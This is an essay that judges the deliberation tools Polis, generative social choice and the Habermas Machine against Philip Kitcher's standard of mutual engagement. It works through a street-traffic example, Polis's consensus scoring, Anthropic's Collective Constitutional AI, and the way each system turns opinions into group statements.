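# Do AI consensus tools produce mutual engagement? Polis, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice judged by Philip Kitcher's standard

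## What Kitcher means by mutual engagement

AI consensus tools collect people's opinions on a disputed question and return statements that many of those people could support. Polis is an online platform where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Its software sorts the voters into clusters and looks for statements that every cluster tends to accept. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to draft a group statement from members' written opinions and to predict how the members will rate the drafts. Generative social choice is a family of methods that use a language model to write candidate statements and a formal rule to select a short list representing a population's range of views.

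Polis, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice can all produce text that people on opposite sides endorse, but people can endorse the same text without understanding one another. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, holds that a collective decision about values is justified when an inclusive, well-informed conversation among mutually engaged people would lead to it. People are mutually engaged when they understand one another's wants and adjust their own in response, seeking an outcome all can accept.

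Kitcher developed the idea for ethics and science policy, and no published work appears to apply it to consensus software. But the philosopher Julia Hermann reports in *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* (Justice Everywhere) that he believes technology can help along the conversations that lead to moral change.

### Adding up preferences and talking them over

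Suppose the residents of a street must decide whether cars may drive through it. One method is aggregation, which uses a rule to combine people's existing preferences into one result. For example, the residents vote, and the option with the most votes wins. If one resident votes to close the street because he wrongly believes that no shop on it needs deliveries, his vote counts as much as that of a resident who knows better, and nothing in the procedure would lead him to discover his mistake.

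Under deliberation, the residents first exchange reasons and information, and they may change their minds about the facts and about what they want. Deliberation can include a vote, because the distinction depends on whether people could revise their preferences before anyone counted them. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren 2013) describes an early version of Kitcher's model in which the imagined participants vote only after they have learned about the options, talked with one another and reconsidered.

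Kitcher turned to deliberation partly because he saw no good way to add up people's interests. Doing so requires a common measure of how well each person's life is going. Keren reports that Kitcher doubts anyone can defend an objective measure of this kind, and that he has no method for combining different people's interests into a collective total. A majority vote needs no such measure, but voters may know little about the options and less about how they would affect other people. Kitcher calls deciding matters this way "vulgar democracy", which Richardson, in the review *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, describes as unconstrained majority rule by untutored citizens.

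### Well-ordered science and the ideal conversation

Kitcher first applied the alternative to research funding. Critics have argued that only ten percent of health research resources go to the diseases that cause ninety percent of the global disease burden. Keren uses this gap to show why a standard is necessary, because anyone who calls the distribution wrong needs an account of how the resources should be distributed. Kitcher introduced his account, called well-ordered science, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Science is well-ordered when its research agenda matches the one that participants in an ideal conversation would endorse.

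The participants in that conversation begin with different preferences about the agenda. They revise these preferences as they learn what practical benefits and understanding each line of research could yield. They then talk with one another, all aiming at a consensus that fairly represents everyone's preferences, and are prepared to revise their own again when they recognise what others need. Information alone brings about only the first revision, because a citizen could know exactly which diseases a research programme would neglect and still not care.

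In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, Larroulet Philippi (2019) explains the two revisions as a cognitive restriction and an affective one. Tutoring by scientists supplies the cognitive restriction. Mutual engagement supplies the affective restriction, which excludes voters who are, in Kitcher's words, "completely absorbed in their own self-directed wishes". Kitcher did not think anyone had to hold this conversation to use it as a standard, but critics dispute whether its result means much if the conversation never takes place.

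In *The Ethical Project* (2011) Kitcher extended the ideal from science to moral questions in general. His summary of the book, *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012), begins with psychological altruism, an animal's capacity to change its wishes, emotions and intentions in response to those it perceives in others. The change counts as altruism only if the animal isn't hoping to satisfy its original wishes later by making it. On Kitcher's account, our ancestors had enough of this capacity to live in groups, but not peacefully, and ethics began when members of small bands sat down together and worked out rules to remedy the failures of altruism. Kitcher infers that morality has no experts, philosophers included, and that people who disagree about how to live have to work it out among themselves.

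Much of this history is conjecture, and Kitcher presents parts of it as an account of how things could have happened. Thomas (2014), in *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors*, objects that it makes early societies look too equal, since many Native American societies of the contact period had firm social divisions that shut some adults out of rule-making. Kitcher (2022), in *Naturalising Kant*, also supports the standard with three other histories: the abolition of slavery in the New World, the widening of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. In all three, he finds that people ignored others who had a stake in the matter, left assumptions unchecked and made almost no effort to engage with rival points of view.

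From these failures he draws three norms for moral deliberation:

- It should include representatives of all the perspectives found among the people whom the issue affects.
- It should use the best available information, and nobody should appeal dogmatically to premises whose credentials are in dispute.
- The participants should aim for an outcome all can accept.

Kitcher calls the full version of that last norm mutual engagement. It adds that participants listen and try to enter into one another's perspectives while they search for such an outcome.

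Kitcher treats inclusion, information and mutual engagement as distinct requirements of an ideal conversation. They appear in the seventh of the eleven principles of his method, which Kellogg (2022) lists in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, a review of Kitcher's 2021 book. A referendum in which every adult votes after reading an accurate booklet could do well on inclusion and information even if no voter considers what other voters want. A village council whose members know and care for one another may be highly engaged and still leave out every tenant in the village. It is therefore valuable for a consensus tool to reach a hundred thousand people, but that reach is not evidence of mutual engagement.

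### From correcting errors to extended mirroring

The 2012 précis contains Kitcher's fullest short description of what engaged people do. The street example can illustrate it. A shopkeeper wants cars let through because her stock arrives by van, and a father wants them kept out because his daughter has asthma.

The first requirements are cognitive. Kitcher writes that a conversation is defective when it rests on mistakes about the natural world. It is also defective when people are wrong about how actions affect others, wrong about what others prefer, or unaware of how those preferences would change once discussion had shown everyone what the others want. Suppose the shopkeeper knows that the father wants no cars at all. Her knowledge is accurate, but it is incomplete if he would accept some cars after learning how her deliveries work. Even a perfect record of what people want before they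 talk would not satisfy Kitcher, because participants also need to know how talking would change what they want.

Participants then filter their desires, setting aside any that conflict with the agreed elements of their ethical practice. Suppose the shopkeeper also hoped that the traffic would ruin the café opposite. If the residents agree that nobody should seek a neighbour's ruin for its own sake, they set aside that hope but still consider her need for deliveries. The filter can only be as good as the ethical practice behind it, as the Quaker John Woolman found when he began to doubt slavery among people who took it for granted.

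Primitive mirroring is the defining step of mutual engagement, in which a person sees what another person wants and changes their own preferences to give some priority to satisfying that want. The shopkeeper has mirrored the father if she understands why he wants clean air and now wants it for his daughter to some degree herself. Kitcher does not say how much priority is enough, but the parallel with psychological altruism suggests a limit on what counts. If the shopkeeper concedes a car-free Sunday only so that the father will support her in a later dispute about parking, she has made a bargain without changing her own preferences.

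Primitive mirroring will not settle every conflict. The shopkeeper and the father may each give weight to the other's wants and still disagree. In extended mirroring they also consider how other people, such as the bus driver, the tenant above the shop and the neighbour who cannot walk far, react to the conflict. They then consider how these people assess one another's reactions, and how they assess those assessments. Kitcher calls the sequence indefinitely complex, so no actual person could finish it, but people can go one or two rounds further than they otherwise would.

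Each participant then needs a way to turn these reactions into one overall evaluation, which Kitcher calls a scheme of balancing. The shopkeeper might give every resident's reaction equal weight. The father might give most weight to whoever stands to suffer the worst harm. Because their schemes differ, they could reach different conclusions even with identical information about everybody on the street.

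### Agreement as overlap

The strongest agreement such a conversation could produce is full unanimity, in which everybody ranks all the options in the same order, but that would make the participants copies of one another. *Naturalising Kant* describes a weaker kind of agreement. Each person draws up an acceptable set of options they can live with, whether or not any is a favourite. They do so as fellow-citizens who know that others have different aspirations. They might all arrive at the same set but rank its members differently. Kitcher also describes a still weaker consensus, in which the sets need only have at least one option in common.

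With two people and three options, the idea looks like this:

| Option | Shopkeeper | Father |
|---|---|---|
| A: cars every day | first choice, acceptable | third choice, unacceptable |
| B: cars on weekdays only | second choice, acceptable | second choice, acceptable |
| C: no cars | third choice, unacceptable | first choice, acceptable |

The shopkeeper's acceptable set is {A, B} and the father's is {B, C}. The intersection is {B}, so the two have a consensus of the weaker kind even though B is nobody's favourite. Counting first choices would miss this consensus, since A and C receive one vote each and B receives none. A system that gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third would also miss it, because every option ends up with two points. Both methods use only rankings, which do not show which options each person finds acceptable.

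For a group of *n* people with acceptable sets S₁ to Sₙ, the intersection S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ must contain at least one option. Overlap between every pair is not enough. If a third resident could accept A and C but not B, she would share one option with the shopkeeper and another with the father, but no option would be acceptable to all three. Adding one more person with a narrow set can always empty the intersection.

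A simple rule can find an overlap. Residents tick every option they could live with, and anyone can then look for an option that everybody ticked. This too is aggregation, and it doesn't explain why people ticked what they did. Suppose the shopkeeper at first accepted only A, because she thought the father was fussy about noise and assumed that her supplier would come only on Saturdays. No option was then acceptable to everybody. After she hears about the asthma and finds out that the supplier can come on Fridays, she accepts B as well, partly because she has corrected a mistake and partly because what the father wants now counts with her. Her ticks would look the same if she had accepted B because she was tired of meetings, or because false consciousness had taught her to expect little.

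### When agreement fails

Kitcher allows that a conversation may end without any overlap. The participants' last task is then to explain their schemes of balancing and discuss them, in particular how each scheme might respond to everyone's predicament. The shopkeeper would have to say that she counts heads, and the father that he gives priority to the worst harm. Each could then ask what the other's rule would mean for the neighbour who cannot walk far. They may still not agree, but the discussion would show that they disagree about fairness, which could otherwise be mistaken for a disagreement about cars.

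If the participants still divide into groups that reject one another's answers, Kitcher suggests that they compare schemes further, put more effort into sympathetic imagination and, where the facts are unsettled, run a trial. People who favour an answer may organise their own relations around it and see what happens. Kitcher, following John Stuart Mill, calls this an experiment of living. Others must first assess the plan, because not every experiment is permissible.

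The disagreements people should tolerate are those between groups in conditional mutual engagement. Both groups see that the issue is unresolved, and each grants that, if the other's beliefs were true, the other would have met the requirements of ideal deliberation. Suppose half the street expects a weekend closure to bankrupt the shops, half does not, and nobody has good evidence either way. Each half can say that the other has considered everybody's wants and would be right if its forecast were right. A faction that gave the child's asthma no weight would not qualify, because its fault would remain even if all its forecasts came true. Nor would a faction that refused to admit the issue was unresolved.

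Kitcher is fairly hopeful that such cases will be fewer than people suppose. He argues in the précis that real discussions almost never come near the ideal conditions, so we can learn little from their failure about what those conditions would achieve. He adds that loving families and tightly-knit communities often do work through difficult problems. The first point is sound but limited. The second is weaker evidence about strangers, who would have to acquire the affection that families start with. In *Naturalising Kant*, Kitcher calls the empirical evidence scant, though he reports that deliberations of this form have succeeded in a few places and on a few issues.

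### Five tests

Kitcher's conditions convert fairly easily into a checklist, though he does not offer one himself. The tests below adapt his wording, and each is based on a particular passage.

| Test | What participants must do | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate grasp | Know what others want, what a decision would do to them, and how discussion would change their wants | Kitcher, précis: the cognitive conditions |
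| Adjustment | Change their own preferences to give others' wants some priority | Kitcher, précis: primitive mirroring |
| Wider weighing | Judge remaining conflicts in light of many other people's reactions | Kitcher, précis: extended mirroring and schemes of balancing |
| Acceptability to all | Search for an outcome that falls within everyone's acceptable set | Kitcher, *Naturalising Kant*: overlapping sets and the third condition |
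| Open treatment of remaining disagreement | State how they balance competing claims, and say which differences they can tolerate and why | Kitcher, précis: explicit schemes and conditional mutual engagement |

The five tests in the table leave out inclusion and information because Kitcher treats them as separate norms, and a tool may meet both while failing every test. Distinguishing information from accurate grasp takes some judgment. Knowing how traffic affects air quality falls under information, while knowing that the air on this street keeps a particular girl indoors falls under accurate grasp, because one learns it by attending to her and her father. Kitcher's 2011 version, as Larroulet Philippi describes it, counts only the affective restriction as mutual engagement, whereas his 2022 version includes the effort to enter into other people's perspectives.

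Few actual conversations would pass all five tests in full, and extended mirroring has no natural end point. But Kitcher uses ideals to diagnose flaws in an existing state of affairs and identify a direction for improvement, so the tests are still useful when they are only partly met. For example, a tool could help people understand accurately what others want without making them care, or it could find an overlap among people's acceptable sets without anyone having adjusted theirs.

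### Thomas's objection

All five tests concern what goes on in people's minds and conversations. Thomas thinks this focus is a mistake, and calls Kitcher's normative account "far too cognitive and psychological". The objection is to essays in *Preludes to Pragmatism* (2012), where Kitcher combines Adam Smith's idea that people act as mirrors in which others see their own conduct with the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that moral inquiry should proceed by experiment. Thomas argues that Kitcher lets Smith's idea dominate and reduces Dewey's experiments to thought experiments.

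This leaves out habit in Dewey's sense, a working adaptation between a person's capacities and the surroundings that support them. Because surroundings are part of a habit, reflection alone will rarely change one. Thomas observes that people praise equality and go on honouring those who grew rich by disenfranchising others. In the street example, the shopkeeper might sincerely come to want fewer cars, but if her supplier went back to Saturday deliveries, she would be arguing for option A again within a month. A loading bay around the corner would do more to preserve her change of heart than another evening of discussion.

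Kellogg makes a similar objection to Kitcher's later method, arguing that preferences are grounded in habits and that shared habits are hard to change through discourse alone. Kellogg's example is assisted dying in the United States, where abstract arguments about autonomy had long opposed those about the right to life. In Kellogg's account, it took the conviction and imprisonment of Dr Jack Kevorkian in 1999 to open the topic to considerations beyond homicide and suicide.

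The objection is stronger against the essays than against the rest of Kitcher's work. Thomas grants that *The Ethical Project* is better balanced, and the book's experiments of living are changes in how people arrange their lives. *Naturalising Kant* calls for forums where people can have their complaints heard, and for an education that trains children from early on to deliberate with increasingly diverse groups. In the abstract of a lecture, *Ethics as a Human Project*, Kitcher says the main errors in his earlier account of how ethics began were overemphasizing linguistic exchange and altruism. But that concession is about the history, and mirroring one another's wants remains the core of the method.

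The objection has two consequences for assessing a consensus tool. First, the tests apply only to the conversation itself, so a group could pass all of them one evening and drift back to its old preferences afterwards. Assessors would have to observe the group again later to find evidence of lasting change. Second, the tool is part of its users' surroundings. People who meet their neighbours' opinions mainly as short statements with agree and disagree buttons may get into the habit of rating opinions without asking why anyone holds them.

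## How Polis and generative social choice select statements

People on Polis mostly rate short statements. An organiser posts an open question with a few seed statements. Participants then see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who finds a view missing can add a statement for other participants to vote on. Participants can't reply to statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the platform has no threads by design, because threads let individuals take a conversation off topic.

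Polis selects statements from votes alone, without processing the statements' wording, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without adaptation when civic activists in Taiwan began using it for national policy questions in 2015. People have since held thousands of policy conversations on Polis, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), which considers adding language models to the platform. Generative social choice instead uses participants' free-form writing about a topic.

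### From votes to clusters

Polis records the votes in a matrix with one row per participant and one column per statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Many participants never see a large share of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes, since the averages would bunch them together in the middle.

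Polis then uses principal components analysis to reduce the matrix to a two-dimensional map. The axes are the two directions along which the rows differ most, and people who voted alike land near one another. To divide the map into clusters, Polis assigns each person to the nearest of several centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. It tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. It never tries one, so even people who agree on nearly everything will appear as at least two groups.

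Next, Polis finds statements that typify each cluster. It estimates how likely the cluster's members are to agree with a statement and divides this by the same estimate for everyone else. It favours statements with a high ratio that is unlikely to be due to chance. If a cluster has no such statement, Polis lists statements that its members are unusually likely to reject. The organiser receives all this in a report and can also show participants the map while they vote.

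The best-known example is a Taiwanese conversation about whether Uber should operate legally. Organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public, and close to 2,000 people took part. After filtering, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants fell into two clusters, one for Uber and one against. The map's two axes captured 22 percent and 6.2 percent of the variation in the votes, so the map left out more than 70 percent of it.

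Both clusters nevertheless agreed that fair regulation and liability insurance were important. Small and colleagues also noticed that some topics divided people under one wording and united them under another. The anti-Uber cluster tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but its members did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. Voting can uncover a wording that unites people if somebody submits it. Finding one is useful to a government that has to write a regulation, and it can happen without anyone on either side changing their mind.

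### Group-aware consensus

To find common ground, Polis gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which is high only when every opinion cluster tends to agree with it. For each cluster, it estimates the probability that a member would agree:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates over all clusters. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and they matter less as votes accumulate. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

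Suppose ten residents of the street in the earlier example vote on three statements. Seven of them, including the shopkeeper, form one cluster, and the father and two neighbours form the other.

| Statement | Cluster of seven | Cluster of three | Raw approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: Cars should have access every day | 7 agree | 0 agree | 7 of 10 | 8/9 × 1/5 = 0.18 |
| Y: Cars should have access on weekdays only | 5 agree | 2 agree | 7 of 10 | 6/9 × 3/5 = 0.40 |
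| Z: Cars should stay out while the fumes make a child ill | 1 agrees | 3 agree | 4 of 10 | 2/9 × 4/5 = 0.18 |

X and Y have the same number of approvals, but group-aware consensus scores Y more than twice as high because no one in the smaller cluster supports X. This keeps the majority's position from being presented as common ground, and it gives each of the smaller cluster's three members more influence than a simple count would. One more agreement from the smaller cluster would raise Y's score to 0.53, compared with 0.47 for one more from the larger cluster.

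But the same multiplication also gives Z a low score, equal to X's. The three can keep X off the consensus list but need support from the seven to get Z onto it. If the organiser publishes only the highest-scoring statements, readers will learn that the street leans towards weekday access but not that a child is ill.

Polis does keep Z elsewhere. Members of the small cluster are 3.6 times as likely to agree with it as other residents are (4/5 against 2/9), so Z would be a strong candidate for the statements that typify the cluster. Small and colleagues say that the platform respects minority dissent. That is a fair description of the full report, where a careful reader could find Z, but a less fair one of the consensus list, which an official with little time is most likely to use.

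The protection also depends on how the residents are clustered. Suppose votes on other matters had split them into two clusters of five, with two of the objectors in one and one in the other. Three people in one cluster and four in the other would then support X. Its score would rise from 0.18 to 0.41, even though no votes on X had changed. A minority that agrees about one thing and is divided on everything else may get no protection from the formula.

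The score also depends on the number of clusters. If 80 percent of every cluster agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.64 with two clusters and 0.33 with five. The same score can therefore reflect different levels of agreement in conversations with different numbers of clusters.

Agreement also affects which statements people see. Polis chooses each participant's next statement partly at random, but it gives more weight to statements that are new, help to place people on the map or have wide support. The weight for support rises with the square of the estimated approval rate. If an eleventh resident joined the street's conversation, and Y and Z were equal in other respects, Polis would be about two and a half times as likely to show them Y as Z. The gap would probably be smaller in practice because Z separates the clusters well.

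Finally, the votes don't measure how much an issue matters to each voter. The father's agreement with Z counts the same as that of a neighbour who clicked without much thought. Small and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose letting participants mark a statement as important to them.

### Using Polis to write principles for a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, used Polis to let members of the public draft rules for a language model. They relied on Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail.

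They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. The average participant cast 34 votes, enough to cover at most about an eighth of the final list.

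The organisers chose the cut-off for group-aware consensus, and participants had no say in it. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and, to make training more likely to succeed, took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, or roughly 85 percent agreement in each of the two clusters Polis found. The median statement scored 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 passed. After the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, the public constitution contained 75 principles by Anthropic's (2023) count.

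The filter removed statements on both sides of a familiar political dispute. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives two examples that were left out of the constitution for lack of consensus between the clusters. One said the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other said it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers did not ask the two clusters to work out a position between them.

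Leaving out both statements may not make the model neutral. If a user asks about compulsory vaccination, the model will still produce some answer, which may favor one side. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address conflicts between principles and left such trade-offs to the model. They also suggest that letting participants deliberate with one another, which their process did not do, could produce a more reflective public voice.

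A statement that most participants favour can still fail if one cluster rejects it, so the formula is not quite the kind of majority rule that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes, in which principles chosen by most participants govern. That description fits better when dissenters are scattered across the clusters. With a cut-off of about 85 percent in each cluster, a principle could pass even if one person in seven in each cluster objected.

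The organisers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other in mathematics and language understanding. These results suggest that public input need not make a model worse, but they do not show whether the participants understood one another.

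### Statements that no participant wrote

Polis can select only from what participants submit. If no resident thinks of weekday access, no amount of voting will find it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, remove this limit by treating every well-formed statement on the topic as a candidate. Since nobody could list all these statements, let alone vote on them, their method relies on a language model to answer two kinds of request, called queries:

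- A *discriminative query* names a person and a statement. The answer is a prediction of how highly the person would rate the statement.
- A *generative query* names a set of people and a number *r*. The answer is the statement that gets the highest possible rating from its *r*-th most enthusiastic supporter in the set.

The number *r* sets how many members of the set the statement has to please. If *r* equals the size of the set, the query returns the statement that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, which is a lowest common denominator. If *r* is 1, the statement only has to please one member.

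The method uses these queries to build its short list, called a slate. With *n* people and *k* places on the slate, each statement should represent about *n*/*k* people. The algorithm fills one place at a time:

1. Make a generative query about everyone who does not yet have a statement, with *r* set to *n*/*k*, rounded up.
2. Add the resulting statement to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the *n*/*k* people who would rate it highest, match them to it and set them aside. Where *n*/*k* is not a whole number, some statements get one person more than others.

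If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Under this condition, whenever all members of a group of at least *n*/*k* people would rate some possible statement at a given level or higher, at least one of them is matched to a statement that he or she rates at that level or higher.

The proof looks at the round in which the algorithm first sets aside a member of the group. Until then the whole group was still available, so there was a statement that at least *n*/*k* of the remaining people would rate at the required level or higher. The generative query must therefore have returned a statement whose *n*/*k*-th highest rating is also at least that level. The member set aside was among the *n*/*k* people who rated this statement highest, and so rates it at the required level or higher too.

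In the street example, suppose residents rate statements from 0 to 4, and the father and his two neighbours all give Z a 4. With a slate of four, a group needs 10/4 = 2.5 people to have a claim, so the three qualify, and at least one of them must be matched to a statement that he or she rates 4. With a slate of three, a group needs 10/3 ≈ 3.3 people, so the three have no claim of their own. They could join the one member of the large cluster who agreed with Z. But if that person rates Z only 2, the four can claim only a statement rated 2, and Y might already satisfy that claim.

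So the organiser's choice of slate length can determine whether a minority has any guarantee. Even with a slate of four, the guarantee covers only one member of the group, and the other two could be matched to statements they dislike. The slate also doesn't have to include Z, since any other statement that this member rates 4 would satisfy the guarantee.

### How far the guarantee holds in practice

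Real language models answer queries imperfectly and can read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query is limited to slightly fewer than *n*/*k* people, no algorithm can guarantee representation, however many queries it makes. Their proof uses an artificial world with so many narrow statements that every small set of people has one that appeals only to them.

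Real opinions probably have more structure. "Generative Social Choice" measures this structure with the VC-dimension, a concept from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest group of people in which every subset has a statement that appeals to all its members and to no one else in the group. If this number is finite, the algorithm can query random samples of people and still satisfy the condition with high probability. The necessary sample size depends on the length of the slate and the complexity of the opinions, but not on the size of the population, so a national consultation would not need larger samples than a local one.

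*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to imperfect queries. If the model's predicted ratings can be off by one level, the guarantee weakens by two levels, and errors in the generative query can weaken it further. The paper proves that no other algorithm could do better on this point. A generative query may also find statements with less support than the best possible one. A group must then be larger to have a claim, so groups that were barely large enough lose theirs first. If such queries reach only 90 percent of the possible support, for example, a group would need more than 3.3 people, and the three residents would lose their claim on a slate of four.

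The same work replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit, divided among opinions according to how many people hold them. If nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite, a slate with one sentence for each would mislead readers about how common the two views are. The new rule gives the nine about nine tenths of the words. This is a good way to report how common each view is, but a serious objection may come from a single person. The father would have about a tenth of the words to explain the asthma.

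Fish and colleagues tested the original method in November 2023 with a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views in their own words and to rate six example statements. To check the discriminative queries, they hid each person's six ratings one at a time and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, predict the hidden rating from the rest of that person's answers. Most of the 600 predictions fell within one step of the true rating on a five-step scale, though they leaned towards the middle. Generative queries were harder because GPT-4 tended to write bland statements when it received the views of many people at once. The researchers therefore also gave it the views of small groups of like-minded people and kept the best results. Later models would probably make fewer of these errors.

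The algorithm produced five statements, and a new sample of 100 US residents rated them. Each person was matched to one statement, so that every statement represented 20 people. Seventy-five people said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", 18 said "mostly" and 7 gave a lower rating.

These numbers are impressive, but four of the five statements were about privacy or users' control over their data, and the fifth was about truthfulness. *Generative Social Choice* defends the repetition on the grounds that 72 of the original 100 participants had raised privacy or control unprompted. But 35 had worried that information from a chatbot could lead directly to harm, and no statement was mainly about that.

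High ratings may also be weak evidence for the method. GPT-4 wrote the six example statements before anybody answered the survey. One was that users should always be able to opt out of personalisation, and 49 of the first 100 participants said it captured their opinion perfectly. Fish and colleagues caution that the two samples' ratings are not directly comparable because the participants had prepared differently. Even so, a model could apparently write a widely popular statement on this topic without consulting anyone. A more divisive topic would better test whether a slate can represent people who disagree.

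Boehmer and colleagues came closer to such a test when they ran their version on 41 participants in a Polis conversation about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. It used the participants' comments but not their votes. The slate earned an average rating of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6. The best of the four alternatives, a single prompt asking the model for a proportional summary, earned 3.06. But the researchers had picked the 41 participants by hand so that their suggestions would overlap, and all the ratings came from GPT-4o, which also wrote the statements, rather than from people in Bowling Green.

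### Both methods on the five tests

The marks below reflect only what each method's design requires of its participants. Organisers can add other stages, such as the face-to-face meetings that followed the Polis vote in Taiwan, and those meetings might pass tests that Polis fails.

| Test | Polis | Generative social choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate grasp | Partly met | Not met |
| Adjustment | Not met | Not met |
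| Wider weighing | Not met | Not met |
| Acceptability to all | Partly met | Not met |
| Open treatment of remaining disagreement | Partly met | Partly met |

Polis earns its mark for accurate grasp because people must read one another's statements to vote on them, and may also see how the clusters differ. But they cannot ask what somebody meant, and a short statement has little room for reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that tools built on discrete statements and votes may miss deeper engagement with the reasoning behind different perspectives. Some of them helped build the Habermas Machine, a rival approach, but the limitation follows directly from Polis's lack of replies. In generative social choice, participants answer a survey alone and need never see what anyone else wrote.

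Neither method requires participants to adjust what they want. The shopkeeper can vote on a hundred statements, or write a page about her deliveries, without giving any weight to what the father wants. Small and colleagues hoped that showing people their common ground, while mirroring their group identities back to them, would help resolve deadlocks. But this mirroring shows participants their own group's position, whereas Kitcher's primitive mirroring requires them to take on some of what others want.

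Both methods fail on wider weighing, though this is easy to overlook because they do combine many people's reactions. Polis multiplies approval across clusters, and generative social choice allots space by headcount. Each formula amounts to a scheme of balancing that the designers chose in advance, so participants have no chance to apply their own.

Polis partly addresses acceptability by identifying statements with support in every cluster. But participants vote on whether they agree with a statement, and the shopkeeper might disagree with weekday access and still be able to live with it. Polis also measures support by cluster rather than by individual, so Y can rank first even though three of the ten residents did not agree with it. Generative social choice does not look for an outcome that everyone could accept, since each statement only has to satisfy its own share of the population.

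Both methods can show disagreement. A Polis report lists the statements most typical of each cluster, and a generative social choice slate can include statements that contradict one another. A reader of either could see that some residents want cars on the street and others want them kept out. To pass the test in full, the residents would also have to explain how they weigh a shop's deliveries against a child's health, and say whether they could tolerate a neighbour who weighs them differently, but neither method prompts them to do this.

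## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine writes one statement for a whole group, asks the members to criticise it and then writes another. This is closer to a conversation than Polis or generative social choice, since people can object to a draft in their own words and then read a new one that may take account of the objection. But the members never address one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as a "caucus mediator", a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing something they might all accept.

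The Habermas Machine's developers named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held, in their summary, that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. Kitcher allows that even an ideal conversation may end without agreement.

### One session from start to finish

In each session, up to five people spend about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Before the first question and after the last, each person rates how much they agree with a stated position on each issue. Each question takes about 15 minutes and has five steps.

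| Step | What each person does | What each person sees of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Writes 10 to 200 words in private | Nothing |
| First vote | Rates and ranks four draft group statements | Their views, as blended in the drafts |
| Critique | Comments in private on the winning draft | The draft that the group's combined rankings favoured |
| Second vote | Rates and ranks four revised drafts | Their objections, if the revised drafts reflect them |
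| Final choice | Chooses between the first winner and the revised winner | The two winning texts |

The opinions average 65 words and usually include a reason, so they give the system more information than a vote on Polis would, but they go only to the software. If the residents of the street used the system, the father might read in a draft that some households depend on deliveries. He would not learn how many neighbours felt this way unless the draft mentioned it, and he would never see what the shopkeeper had written.

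### How five opinions become a draft

The system combines two versions of Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind introduced in 2022, both trained further for this task. The larger one has 70 billion parameters and writes candidate statements after reading the question and everyone's opinions. The researchers trained it on statements that earlier participants had rated as high-quality.

The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, is a reward model, which predicts how much a given person will approve of a given text. It reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and gives the statement a score. To train it, the researchers split earlier participants' rankings into pairs and fitted a standard formula for paired choices, the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*(*x*) is the score of statement *x* for some person, the probability that this person prefers *x* to *y* is:

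e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + e^*r*(*y*))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a separate reward model for each participant, trained on that person's rankings. Tessler and colleagues instead describe a single model for everybody, which is personal only in that it takes each person's text as input. It therefore predicts the father's reactions from only one short paragraph, plus his critique in the second round.

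The system produces each draft in four steps:

1. The larger model writes 16 candidate statements.
2. The reward model scores every candidate for every member, which makes 80 scores for a group of five.
3. The software turns each member's scores into a ranking.
4. The Schulze method, a rule for combining rankings, picks a winner from the five rankings.

The system repeats this until it has four drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that voting therefore happens on two levels. A statement must win a simulated election before anyone in the group can read it, and then win a real election under the same rule.

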